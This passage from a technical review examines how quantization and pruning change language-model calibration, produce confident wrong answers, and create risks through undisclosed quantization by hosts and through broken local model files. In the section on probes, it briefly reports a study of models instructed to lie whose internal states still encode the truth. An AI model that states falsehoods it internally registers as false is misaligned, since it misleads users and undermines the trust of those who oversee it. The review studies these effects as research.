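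Whether studies recalibrate the models is probably the most important difference between them. Suppose a base model is right 60% of the time and has a raw confidence of 0.80 in every answer, while its compressed version is right 56% of the time and has a raw confidence of 0.79. Compression then raises raw ECE from 0.20 to 0.23. Fitting a separate recalibration curve to each model lowers their confidence to about 0.60 and 0.56, which removes nearly all of the error. The remaining ECE could easily be 0.020 for the base model and 0.015 for the compressed one. In that case, one study could correctly report that compression made calibration worse on raw scores, while another correctly reported an improvement on recalibrated scores.

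The starting points differ. LLaMA's 4-point increase on HellaSwag is a modest change to a score that was already very poor, whereas Wu and colleagues' scores had already been recalibrated.

Answer format matters most under severe compression. On a four-option test, the chosen option always has a probability of at least 25%, and that probability can stay near 95% even if the model is guessing. Guessing is right about 25% of the time, so the raw calibration error would be about 70 points. By contrast, when a model collapses, the calibration error (ECE) of its recalibrated free-text answers falls. Only Wu and colleagues compressed models this far, so the other studies include no collapsed models that would lower their error.

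Even when two studies use raw scores, compression can improve calibration in one and worsen it in the other, depending on whether the original model was underconfident or overconfident. If accuracy falls from 70% to 66% while confidence stays at 60%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. If confidence stays at 80%, the gap grows from 10 points to 14. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) reports a pattern like this in models that process both images and text. Models trained on carefully selected data started out underconfident and often became better calibrated after quantization, while those trained on noisier web data started out overconfident and became worse calibrated. Language models tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, so the choice of test could also affect whether compression improves or worsens calibration.

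If this explanation is right, compression mainly changes what a raw score means, and a new curve or threshold can correct for much of that. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) supports this with a method that uses test questions to choose when a model should answer. When the method was fitted separately at 16, 8 and 4 bits, the error rate stayed below its 10% limit at every precision for all three models tested. The share of questions the models answered was more sensitive to quantization. Refitting can therefore control errors, but possibly by withholding more answers.

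Wu and colleagues already have the raw scores for their free-text answers. Publishing ECE before and after recalibration would show how much of the disagreement comes from that step.

### Is a compressed large model better calibrated than a small uncompressed one?

Someone with a fixed amount of memory often has to choose between a large compressed model and a small uncompressed one. A 32-billion-weight model at 4 bits needs about 16 gigabytes for its weights, and a 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits needs about 14. The Qwen2.5 results from Zhong and colleagues allow four rough comparisons of this kind. They use UBCE, and lower is better.

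| Larger model, 4-bit GPTQ | UBCE | Smaller model, 16-bit | UBCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, about 1.5 GB | 0.408 | 0.5B, about 1 GB | 0.666 |
| 7B, about 3.5 GB | 0.441 | 1.5B, about 3 GB | 0.460 |
| 14B, about 7 GB | 0.443 | 3B, about 6 GB | 0.394 |
| 32B, about 16 GB | 0.184 | 7B, about 14 GB | 0.357 |

The larger model scores better in three of the four pairs, by a wide margin in two. Compression hardly changed UBCE in the 32-billion-weight model (0.187 before, 0.184 after), so its advantage over the 7-billion-weight model comes from size. But UBCE also rewards extreme confidence, so these results don't establish that the larger models are better calibrated. They could be better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or more certain on questions where certainty improves the score.

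*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared a 4-bit Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion weights to a 16-bit SmolVLM2 with 500 million. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.265 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.329 for SmolVLM2, so the compressed model seems to be better calibrated.

That average combines two tests with opposite results. On questions about images, Qwen had a confidence of about 0.999 in every answer and was right 55.6% of the time, so its ECE must have been about 0.44. On image captions, SmolVLM2 had an ECE of 0.431. Combined with the averages, these figures imply the following:

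| Test | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 4-bit | SmolVLM2 500M, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | about 0.44 | about 0.23 |
| Image captions | about 0.09 | 0.43 |

The compressed model was much worse calibrated on the questions and much better calibrated on the captions. The caption result is doubtful, because a caption counted as correct if it shared just one content word with the reference. Long captions also tend to contain some improbable words, which may have made SmolVLM2 look underconfident. Because the two models differ in design and training as well as in size and precision, Erol does not attribute the differences to compression.

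Qwen's confidence is the same on all the image questions, so no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. For someone choosing between the models, this is a bigger problem than Qwen's expected calibration error (ECE).

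## Why can confidence survive when the correct answer does not come out?

After mild compression, Llama's median confidence in the wrong answers that replaced its correct ones was around one half. Several mechanisms could explain this, and more than one may affect the same answer. The best-supported explanation is that many lost answers had only narrowly outranked a rival, so the wrong answer that replaced them already had almost as much probability. Good evidence also shows that a pruned model often still ranks the right answer near the top, although this explains the error better than the confidence. The formula for sequence confidence adds to the effect by raising the scores of longer answers. Two other explanations are still hypotheses. A model may still register a subject as familiar after losing the fact, and retraining may restore a confident tone without restoring the knowledge.

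### Near ties between the right answer and a rival

Suppose the base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.48 and a rival 0.45. The gap between their raw scores is ln(0.48/0.45), or about 0.06. If compression shifts the gap by 0.13 in the rival's favour, their probabilities swap, and the model gives the wrong answer with a probability of 0.48. The model is as confident as before because the rival already had a probability of 0.45. If the right answer had led by 0.90 to 0.05, the gap would have been 2.9, about 45 times as wide, and the same shift would not have changed the model's answer.

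Almeida Felicio derives how often such swaps should happen if compression adds a small random disturbance to every raw score:

share of changed tokens ≈ ρ(0) × σ / √π

Here σ is the typical size of the disturbance, and ρ(0) measures how densely the gaps between the top two tokens cluster near zero. If 5% of positions have a gap below 0.5, the density is about 0.1, and a disturbance of 0.2 changes about 1.1% of the tokens. Doubling either the disturbance or the number of near ties doubles the number of changed tokens.

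The derivation also indicates which token replaces the original top one. The chance that the replacement was ranked third or lower shrinks with the square of σ, so under mild compression it is nearly always the old runner-up. Real compression is close to random noise, though not identical. When Almeida Felicio added noise that changed the probabilities by the same overall amount, the noise altered a median of 14% more tokens than real compression did.

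*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) measured near ties directly in two diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. Both the weights and the intermediate values were reduced to 4 bits. On 400 maths problems, this compression changed the top token about half the time when its lead was less than 0.1 (47% in one model and 51% in the other).

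The closest evidence for factual answers comes from questions with fixed options. Proskurina and colleagues found in 2024 that compression shifts probabilities most where the original model had little confidence. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) examined whether the chosen answer changes too. They made 50 quantized models from 10 originals with 0.5 to 14 billion weights and compared their responses on 13 sets of questions about social bias.

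For the nine question sets with fixed options, Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, scaled so that 1 means all options are equally probable. Among answers with entropy above 0.66, between 6% and 21% changed, depending on the question set. Among those below 0.33, at most 1% changed in every set but one, where 6% did. The overall distribution of uncertainty hardly changed. Near ties would produce this combination, because when the top two options swap places, the answer changes but their probabilities stay about the same.

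Hua and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty causes the changes. They trained one copy of a 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model to favour one answer more firmly and another to split its probability evenly between two answers, then rounded the weights of both to 4 bits. The more uncertain a model was before quantization, the more of its answers changed. But the experiment used only one small model, and its questions were about stereotypes, not facts stored in the weights. Hua and colleagues also note that the training may have changed the model in other ways too.

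### What near ties leave unexplained

A near tie preserves confidence only if the two leading answers share most of the probability. *Precision on Demand* (2026), a study of a small model that switches to more precise weights at uncertain steps, distinguishes such a tie from a flat distribution, in which the probability is spread over many answers. If the top two names have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.04 and hundreds of others share the rest, the two are nearly tied, but whichever wins has a probability of only about 0.05. Near ties of this kind would produce lost answers with low confidence.

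When two tokens are nearly tied, neither can have a probability much above 0.5, so a near-tie can't explain a wrong answer whose deciding token had a probability of 0.9. The medians of 0.50 to 0.60 under 4-bit GPTQ seem to fit a near-tie, but Wu and colleagues recalibrated those values, so they can't be read as the probability of a single token.

Near ties alone also seem unlikely to explain so many losses. Llama lost 22.3% of its correct PopQA answers under 4-bit GPTQ. If about half of all near ties change, as in the diffusion models, roughly 45% of Llama's correct answers would have had to be near ties to explain that loss. The share would be lower if longer answers contained more than one near tie, as they can. Still, some of the lost answers probably had a wider lead.

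*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) quantized the intermediate values of four models, rather than their weights, and tested every model on the same 2,000 trivia and search questions. It then compared answers that a model had given with similar confidence before quantization. Even under the best 4-bit setting, models lost 38% to 56% of their answers to questions that none of the other three could answer, but only 9% to 12% of their answers to questions that all three could. Once the analysis accounted for the other models' knowledge, a model's own confidence barely improved predictions of which answers it would lose.

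Two answers can therefore have the same confidence but differ greatly in how much disturbance they withstand. One possible reason is that compression shifts the scores further for facts that training covered only a few times. The σ in the formula above would then vary from question to question. Adding random noise in place of the real rounding error removed even more answers, so the fragility seems to come from how the model stores the fact, not from anything specific to quantization.

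This result may be compatible with the one on PopQA, where answers about obscure subjects survived better than answers about famous ones. Page views and the number of models that answer a question correctly measure different things, and a question about an obscure subject can still have an easily guessed answer that most models get right. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has sorted one set of lost answers by both measures.

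### The right answer is often outranked, not erased

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Benchmark Illusion* whether pruning removes an answer or only lowers its rank among the model's possible answers. They used WANDA to remove half of the weights in the parts of Qwen3-8B they pruned, then tested the model on 200 questions in each of nine languages. Accuracy in open answering fell by 1.1 percentage points in English but 21.3 in Swahili, which gave them plenty of errors to study.

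Each prompt contained a passage with the information needed, so the experiment tests whether a model can find and write an answer rather than recall one from its weights, as PopQA requires.

Wen and colleagues began with questions that the original model could answer both by writing the answer and by scoring it highest among four options. After pruning, the model often could no longer write the answer but still scored it highest. This happened for 12% of these questions in English and for about a third to a half in the languages below. The last two columns give the accuracy lost to pruning when the model has to write the answer, first with the question alone and then with one worked example in the prompt.

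| Language | Can still pick the answer but not write it | Accuracy lost, no example | Accuracy lost, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 35% | 12.5 points | 1.0 points |
| Russian | 34% | 14.0 points | 3.5 points |
| Swahili | 39% | 23.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Bengali | 50% | 10.0 points | 7.5 points |

Giving the model one example removed most of the loss in three of the four languages. The example was about something else, so it can't have supplied the answers, but it may have shown the model what form of answer to give. Some of the apparent losses may therefore have been formatting problems.

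Wen and colleagues then measured where the first token of the right answer ranked among the pruned model's possible next tokens. For questions where the model could still pick the answer but not write it, the median rank was 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936. For questions that the original model had already failed, it was 17. The 3.5 figure excludes questions that the pruned model failed in both formats, so it describes the answers that were most likely to rank highly.

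Repeated sampling covers all kinds of failures. The program draws tokens at random according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. Wen and colleagues made ten attempts at each of 100 questions per language and checked whether the right answer appeared at least once.

| Share of questions | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer is right | 46.9% | 37.8% |
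| Right answer appears in ten samples | 57.0% | 56.3% |

Across all 900 questions, pruning reduced the number answered correctly by about 82 when the model always chose the most probable token, but it reduced the number with a correct answer among the ten samples by only about 6. These are net figures, so the separate gains and losses could be larger. Sampling is also more likely to find the right answer with these prompts than on PopQA, because a short passage contains only a few dates or names that could answer the question.

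Ten samples recovered the right answer for only 30.2% of the 560 questions that the pruned model got wrong. The original model had also failed many of the questions that sampling did not recover. In repeated runs, sampling recovered 31.4% of the pruned model's failures and 19.5% of the original's, so pruning seems to add errors that are unusually easy to reverse. The recovery rate was 59% in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu, where more of the answers may really be lost.

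Two checks address the objection that picking from a list is simply easier. Using wrong options that closely resembled the right answer made little difference. The model could answer 26.5% of questions only from a list, compared with 27.2% with ordinary options. Lists also helped only if they included the right answer. Accuracy was 46.9% with no list, 42.2% with three wrong options, and 75.8% when the right answer was added to those three.

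The pattern also appeared in Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini, and on a second question set. But in the smaller Qwen3 models, pruning reduced the ability to pick the right option at least as much as the ability to write it, so "outranked" is a poor description of what happened there. Size alone doesn't explain which models show the pattern, because Phi-3-mini is also small and showed it strongly.

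One of Wen and colleagues' examples shows that the label "wrong" can be uncertain. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". The pruned model still ranked the expected first token third, and it picked the exact date from a list. But 1427 is in the 15th century, so the pruned model's answer is vaguer but not false, and high confidence in it would be reasonable.

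### A high rank does not explain high confidence

Wen and colleagues don't report how confident the pruned model was in its wrong answers, and the right answer's rank isn't enough to determine this. The right answer could rank third in a near tie, with the top three tokens at probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25, or far behind a confident wrong answer, with the top three at 0.97, 0.01 and 0.008.

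The sampling results narrow this down a little. If each attempt produces the right answer with probability q, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^10

This is about 10% for q = 0.01, 40% for q = 0.05 and 89% for q = 0.2. Wen and colleagues also sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the total probability, which is a common setting. A wrong first token with a probability of 0.9 or more would therefore have excluded every other token. When sampling did recover an answer, the model's confidence in its wrong first token was usually below 0.9, unless the right answer could also follow that token.

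On the questions whose answers were recovered, the model's errors were thus mostly made with moderate confidence, as expected if the wrong and right answers had nearly equal probability. The unrecovered majority could include very confident errors, questions on which the model spread probability over many answers, or both. A researcher could separate these cases by recording the probabilities of the wrong and right answers for each question.

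Such a test on factual recall would take little new work. Wu and colleagues also pruned Qwen3-8B with WANDA at 50%, so their lost PopQA answers come from nearly the same pruned model. Running the list and sampling tests on those questions without a passage would show whether facts recalled from the weights are also outranked by other answers rather than erased. Wen and colleagues studied only pruning, so quantized models need a separate test.

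### What probes find inside quantized models

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values to see what information those values contain. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) used probes to compare Llama 3.1 8B with its 4-bit AWQ version. They gave both models true and false statements, such as that a city is in a particular country, and recorded the internal values at each layer just before the model judged the statement. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by memorizing topic-specific facts.

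In both models, the probes' accuracy rose sharply over the early layers and levelled off near 100% in the later ones. The result was almost the same when the prompt told the model to lie, even though its written verdicts were then often false. Fu and colleagues describe the models as internally "knowing" the truth, meaning that a simple linear rule can separate true statements from false ones. Quantization did bring the internal values for true and false statements closer together.

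These results support the claim that 4-bit quantization preserves information about truth, but they provide little evidence about lost answers. The 4-bit model judged 95.1% of the simple statements correctly, compared with 97.2% for the original, so it had lost very little that a probe could look for. Judging a statement is also easier than producing the missing fact, much as picking from a list is easier than writing an answer. The model's internal values and output differed because it was instructed to lie, and they differed before quantization too.

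At 2 bits, accuracy on the same statements fell to 85.1% in one version of the model and 68.5% in another, which would provide many more errors to examine with a probe. An informative test for factual recall would present the compressed model with two statements, one containing its own wrong replacement and the other the original right answer. If a probe classified the replacement as false, the model would contain information that its sequence confidence doesn't reflect. If the probe classified it as true, the loss would extend beyond the choice of the next token.

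### How the length adjustment raises confidence

Part of the explanation may lie in the measure. Suppose a wrong name has three tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 0.4, and once that token is in place, the rest of the name is easy to predict, so the other two get 0.95 each. The probability of the whole name is 0.36, but its sequence confidence, which adjusts for length, is

(0.4 × 0.95 × 0.95)^(1/3) = 0.71

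The first token was the only real choice, and the two easy ones after it raised the score. The effect grows with every further token at 0.95:

| Tokens in the answer | Probability of the whole answer | Sequence confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

The formula that Wu and colleagues use counts every token the model generates. If the model writes a full sentence, adding eight routine words with a probability of 0.98 each to the three-token name, the score rises to 0.90 even though the probabilities of the name's tokens are unchanged.

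The length adjustment also means that a near tie can receive a high confidence score. If the first token of a wrong name has a probability of 0.48, against 0.45 for the runner-up, and the next two tokens each have a probability of 0.95, the name's sequence confidence is 0.76. A user who saw only that number could not tell that another first token was almost as likely.

Answer length certainly affects raw scores, because the effect is arithmetic, but it is less clear how much it affects the published medians. Recalibration removes the average effect of length, but not differences between short and long answers. If three-token answers are right less often than one-token answers with the same raw score, a single recalibration curve sets confidence too high for the three-token answers, as it can for tail facts.

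If the replacements for lost answers are usually longer than average, their recalibrated confidence may be too high. If they are about as long as other answers, length can't explain why their confidence is well above the average for all answers. Wu and colleagues don't report answer lengths. They could check the effect of length by fitting a separate curve for each length, or by reporting the probability of the first token where the compressed model's answer differs from the base model's.

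### Familiarity and retraining are hypotheses

A model may still recognize the subject of a question after losing the fact needed to answer it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal signals in Gemma 2 models that distinguish entities the model can recall facts about from those it can't. Changing the strength of these signals could make a model invent facts about unknown entities or refuse to answer questions about known ones. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the model declines to answer by default but signals of a familiar name suppress that response. If the name is familiar but the fact is missing, the model may answer anyway.

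Compression could create that situation if it damages familiarity signals less than it damages individual facts. This is plausible, since a famous name occurs in far more training text than any one fact about the person. But neither of these studies examined compression, and Wu, Wen, Fu and Hua and their colleagues did not look for familiarity signals in their compressed models.

The data are ambiguous about whether familiarity keeps confidence high. If it did, models would be more confident on lost answers about famous subjects than on those about obscure ones. This was usually true on Head-to-Tail, but on PopQA it was true only slightly more than half the time. Familiarity is also a better explanation for why a model answers instead of declining than for why it gives one particular wrong answer a high probability, because a model can recognize a person and still spread its probability over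 ten professions.

Stated confidence may depend on parts of the model that don't store the fact. Zhao and colleagues took wrong answers from two uncompressed models with 3 billion weights and replaced each with the correct answer, leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. For some questions, this sharply lowered the models' preference for a high confidence rating. They traced that preference to a small network, mostly in the middle and later layers. Cutting 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference.

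Much the same components were involved on PopQA and two other question sets. Compression could therefore damage a model's recall of a fact but leave intact the components that raise its stated confidence. However, Zhao and colleagues didn't compress their models, and Wu and colleagues measured token probabilities, not stated confidence, so their results aren't directly linked.

Developers often train a pruned model further to recover some of its performance, and this retraining might also produce confident errors. It raises the probability of every answer in the training text, whether or not the pruned model can still recall the fact. The model can reduce its training error by memorizing those answers and by learning what a short, direct answer looks like. Neither restores the other facts it has lost, but learning the form of an answer could make its guesses more fluent and concentrate probability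 on fewer of them.

Retraining can't explain confidence in the pruned models that Wu and colleagues tested, because they did not retrain any of them. One of their quantization methods, AQLM, fine-tuned the quantized weights for up to ten rounds, but on web text rather than questions and answers. However, all three base models had been trained to follow instructions before compression, and a confident way of answering could have survived from that training.

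To test the effect of retraining, researchers could prune one model and make three copies: one left as it is, one retrained on ordinary text and one retrained on short factual answers. They could then compare confidence on the questions that the original model got right and all three copies get wrong. If confidence rose only in the copy retrained on factual answers, and its training text did not include the questions, the style of the training answers would be a likely cause. A rise in both retrained copies would suggest a more general effect of further training.

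## What are the risks for people and systems that rely on a compressed model?

A lost answer does harm when someone acts on it. Several things have to happen first, and multiplying them gives the expected number of harmful answers:

harmful answers = questions × share lost × share shown to the user × share acted on without checking

Wu and colleagues' results allow rough estimates of the share of answers lost to compression and the share of the resulting wrong answers that users see, but nobody appears to have measured the share that users accept from a compressed model. That share depends partly on how much people trust the model, and they may have formed that trust by using the original.

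### Trust carried over from the base model

Suppose a librarian tries a base model on 100 questions and it gets 80 right. From then on, she double-checks only the kinds of questions it got wrong. Her library then switches to a compressed version, which loses 8 of the 80 right answers and corrects 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Accuracy falls only from 80% to 78%, but errors among the answers she doesn't check rise from 0 to 8, and all 6 corrections are among the answers she still checks.

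Someone who has only read the base model's published scores does not know which topics are safe to ask the compressed model about. The risk is that those scores describe a different model from the one in use. Where the model runs determines whether people can find this out.

### Hosted models that may be quantized without notice

Many people use open models through companies that host them. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a method for testing such services, uses the term "undisclosed quantization" for serving a lower-precision version of a model without making that clear to customers. Companies may do this without malice, since lower precision is a normal way to cut costs.

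Audits have repeatedly found hosted models that behave differently from a reference copy, but none establishes how often undisclosed quantization is the cause. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared reference copies of four Llama models with 31 versions hosted by nine companies in the summer of 2024 and found that several differed.

*DiFR* (2025) examined companies that host Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the compression study. One company's output was close to that of an 8-bit reference copy, as advertised. The output of three others was further from the 16-bit reference. Heavy quantization could explain this, but so could a harmless difference in the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each message begins and ends.

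A larger discrepancy appeared among resellers, which pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 reseller services on six platforms by asking obscure factual questions that the original model answers the same way every time, including some that it consistently gets wrong. Seven services' answers were statistically inconsistent with the original model's. Most of the seven claimed to offer expensive proprietary models. Resellers don't normally have those models' weights and so can't quantize them, so a cheaper substitute model is the more likely explanation.

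*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. The six with labels such as "FP8" (an 8-bit format), "Turbo" or "Fast" scored on average 5.5 percentage points lower than the 13 reference versions on one maths test and 9 points lower on another. The paper presents this as detecting undisclosed quantization, although the hosts had labelled these versions. Customers may still not realize that "Turbo" means lower precision.

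The size of the gap is uncertain. The second maths test, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems, so a 9-point gap amounts to fewer than three problems. Gao and colleagues give two different figures for the largest gap on that test, 9.5 and 12.5 points. The hosts differ in hardware and software as well as in precision.

Developers of open models have noticed similar gaps. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports "widespread" differences between the Kimi team's own service for its models and those of other hosts. The team traced a significant portion of the early complaints to incorrect settings for choosing the next token, which are unrelated to compression.

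### Why customers are unlikely to notice

Quantization can be almost impossible to detect from ordinary text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from the output of their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training texts from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. In earlier work, a similar classifier told different models apart about 98% of the time.

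Despite this result, the 8-bit models may have given different answers. A classifier that looks for differences in style can miss a wrong author's name in an otherwise identical sentence. Cai and colleagues used general conversation prompts and did not check the responses for factual accuracy.

Users also can't rely on a model to tell them whether it has been compressed. When Cai and colleagues asked models about technical details such as their size and quantization, fewer than 5% of the responses were correct. Other tests can sometimes detect a 4-bit version, but *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that success depended on both the model and the prompts.

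A customer who tests a service once could also get a misleading result. *Ventor-QTest* describes a host that sends most requests to a faithful copy of the model and a few to a heavily altered one. The average difference from the original could then be modest even though some answers come from a much worse model. A dishonest host could also recognize test questions and send only those to the original.

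### Files that people run on their own computers

People who run a model on a laptop or private server usually know it is compressed, because they choose the file. But they may not know how it was made or whether anyone tested it. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. These included every file of up to 8 gigabytes in 15 families of models that can write code and follow instructions.

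Seven of the files, or 2.3%, were effectively broken, solving at most 6 of 164 programming problems. All seven were heavily quantized versions of models with at most 4 billion weights, and they made up 14.6% of the 48 files of that kind.

The broken files still produced text at normal speed. When Patodiya asked one of them for a function that returns the length of a string, it wrote a fluent introduction, the function's name and a description of it, but no working code. A programmer would soon notice the missing code, but a wrong birthplace in an equally fluent sentence would be harder to spot.

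Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the original weights, and the compressed weights matched exactly, so the downloads were not corrupted. The library had made the files without a compression sample. For one model with 3 billion weights, adding a sample raised the score from 0 to between 76 and 113 problems at three of the four broken settings. A smaller model from the same family still worked after compression with the same sample-free method, so knowing the method isn't enough to predict which files will fail.

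Less severe damage is easier to miss. A 2-bit version of that smaller model solved 13 of 15 easy problems, enough to pass Patodiya's quick test. But it solved only 10 of 49 other problems, compared with 28 for a 4-bit version. A user who tried a few simple tasks could conclude that the 2-bit model was fine.

The library's pages did not list the compression method or whether anyone had tested the file, so readers could not learn from them how well the compressed model's confidence matched its accuracy. There appears to be no wider survey of whether compressed releases report calibration. Five of the broken files were still available, unchanged, in October 2026, two months after Patodiya first tested them.

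These results come from one independent researcher and cover only programming, so we can't use them to estimate how many files lose factual answers. They also don't cover the models that manufacturers build into phones. But many people use files like the ones tested. Patodiya cites an internet-wide count of more than 320,000 publicly reachable self-hosted services, of which 155,423 ran Ollama. That count would not include private laptops.

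### How people respond to assured wrong answers

In experiments reported by Steyvers and colleagues in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, participants read a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They couldn't see the model's token probabilities. With the model's ordinary explanations, they tended to overestimate its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

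Steyvers and colleagues then changed the explanations so that their wording reflected the model's internal confidence. Participants' estimates moved closer to the model's own, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People can therefore use signs of uncertainty, but Sadi and colleagues found that models often leave them out.

We know of no experiment that compares how much people rely on an original model and on a compressed version of it. If compression changes an answer but leaves its length and tone the same, we expect people to trust it about as much as before. If it also makes answers shorter or less fluent, people might become more suspicious. Both outcomes are plausible, and we can't use the compressed model's confidence scores to determine which is right, because readers see the wording of an answer but not its score.

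An experiment could settle this by giving participants the same questions with answers from either the original or the compressed model, chosen at random. It would need to record how often people accept the answers to questions that only the original model gets right, questions that both models get right and questions that both get wrong. Telling half of the participants that the model is compressed would also show whether disclosure makes people check answers more carefully or just distrust them all.

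### When a program decides whether to answer

An automated system can use a confidence score to decide which answers to show. Let b be the benefit of a right answer and k the cost of a wrong one, and count declining to answer as zero. If an answer has a probability c of being right, its expected value is

c × b − (1 − c) × k

This is positive when

c > k / (b + k)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer when its confidence is above 0.5. If the harm is four times as large as the benefit, the threshold is 0.8, and if it is nine times as large, the threshold is 0.9.

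Out of 10,000 PopQA questions, the uncompressed Llama would answer about 2,600 correctly, and 4-bit GPTQ would lose about 580 of those answers. At least about half of the wrong replacements, or 290, would pass a filter set at 0.5. Each of these subtracts k points from the system's score, and the system also loses the benefit b if the original's right answer would have passed the filter. With b and k both equal to 1, these 290 questions alone would lower the score by 290 to 580 points, though answers that compression corrects would offset some of this.

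The filter could still be working as intended. Because the scores are recalibrated, at least 290 right answers should pass the filter alongside the 290 new errors. Raising the threshold would block some of both. In this case, compression has made the system less useful, but the filter's rule is still the best way to use the available confidence scores.

A more serious problem arises when someone replaces the model with a compressed one but keeps the old threshold. Suppose answers with a raw score of 0.8 are right 70% of the time before compression but only 50% of the time after it. If a right answer gains b = 1 and a wrong one loses k = 1.5, the system should answer only when it has at least a 60% chance of being right. An answer with that score was worth an average of 0.7 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25 before compression, but is worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25 afterwards. The system should now decline,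 but under the old threshold it still answers.

When the stakes are higher, compression may mostly lead to fewer answers. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would block at least half of Llama's new errors, since their median confidence was at most 0.60. The user would then get no answer to a question the base model might have answered, and a person or a more expensive model would have to handle it.

All of this assumes that the system has access to token probabilities, which 4 of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed did not supply in March 2025. A system without them might instead prompt the model for a confidence score, but small models tend to give near-maximum scores whether their answers are right or wrong, so most of the 580 errors could pass almost any threshold.

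The penalty k for a wrong answer can also be hard to estimate when one program passes its output to another. If a wrong date goes into a database, later queries will return it without the original confidence score, and people may treat it as a checked fact.

### Evidence from pruned biomedical models

Wrong answers can be harmful in fields such as medicine. *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues, 2026) studies models that contain many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. All the experts have to stay in memory, so removing some reduces the memory needed to run the model.

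Researchers pruned four models with 20 to 35 billion weights, removing experts in steps of 12.5% without retraining. Five of the six pruning methods used a compression sample of 128 biomedical examples to choose which experts to keep, and the sixth chose at random. The pruned models then answered medical questions and summarized research, including reports of clinical trials. Three smaller commercial models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judged whether each summary was faithful to its source.

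Moderate pruning mostly held up on biomedical tasks. With the better methods, the two Qwen models performed about as well as the originals even after losing half of their experts. The other two models had more trouble, and standard scores didn't always show it:

| Model with half its experts removed | Unfaithful summaries | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 | 44.7%, up from 20.1% before pruning | Similarity to reference summaries almost unchanged; overall performance on text-generation tasks down 7.9% |
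| GPT-OSS | 17.3%, up from 10.5% with 37.5% removed | Similarity to reference summaries almost unchanged; overall performance on text-generation tasks down 3.1% from the original |

These figures are for summaries that combine several research papers. The similarity scores compare a summary's wording and meaning with those of a reference text, and a single wrong number hardly affects them.

After pruning removed a quarter of its experts, a Qwen model summarizing a trial report wrote a concentration in mg/ml instead of ng/ml, making it a million times too high. The model's overall performance had not fallen at this level of pruning. The judge from Anthropic marked the summary as unfaithful, but the other two judges missed the error. Yamaguchi and colleagues picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. Pruning caused the error only if the original model got the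 unit right.

A comparison with human judges suggests that AI judges are least reliable when pruning is light. Three people rated 30 of the summaries. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement between the people and the AI judges was 0.006 on summaries from models that had lost up to a quarter of their experts, and 0.644 on summaries from models that had lost at least 62.5%. The first figure comes from only eight summaries, on which the people's agreement with each other was also limited, at 0.467. Still, an organization that uses one AI model to check another can't assume that the checker will catch subtle errors.

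The pruned models were much less reliable on subjects they weren't pruned for. Removing 37.5% of GPT-OSS's experts raised its rate of unfaithful output on news summaries from 1.3% to 11.1%. This is a risk for a hospital that prunes a model for medical use and then lets staff ask it about anything.

Pruned models could also be easier to mislead. One test gives the model a medical question together with a randomly suggested answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed half of the experts from a Qwen model, which then scored 47.2% on this test with one pruning method and 20.7% with another. Someone who suggests a wrong diagnosis in a question could therefore get different responses from two models with the same name and size.

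The study supports the broader concern that standard scores can miss factual errors, but it doesn't show that the pruned models were confident in those errors. It didn't measure token-based confidence or compare individual answers before and after pruning.

### When compression may still be worth it

Many people who use a compressed model couldn't use the original instead. A model like Llama 3.1 8B may need compression to run on an ordinary laptop at all. A user who can't run the original and can't send private data to a hosting company has to choose between a compressed model, a smaller model and no model.

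If someone can run both versions, the choice depends on how much compression saves. For a system that shows every answer, each right answer that turns wrong costs b + k. Compression is therefore worthwhile if

saving per question > (b + k) × (share lost − share gained)

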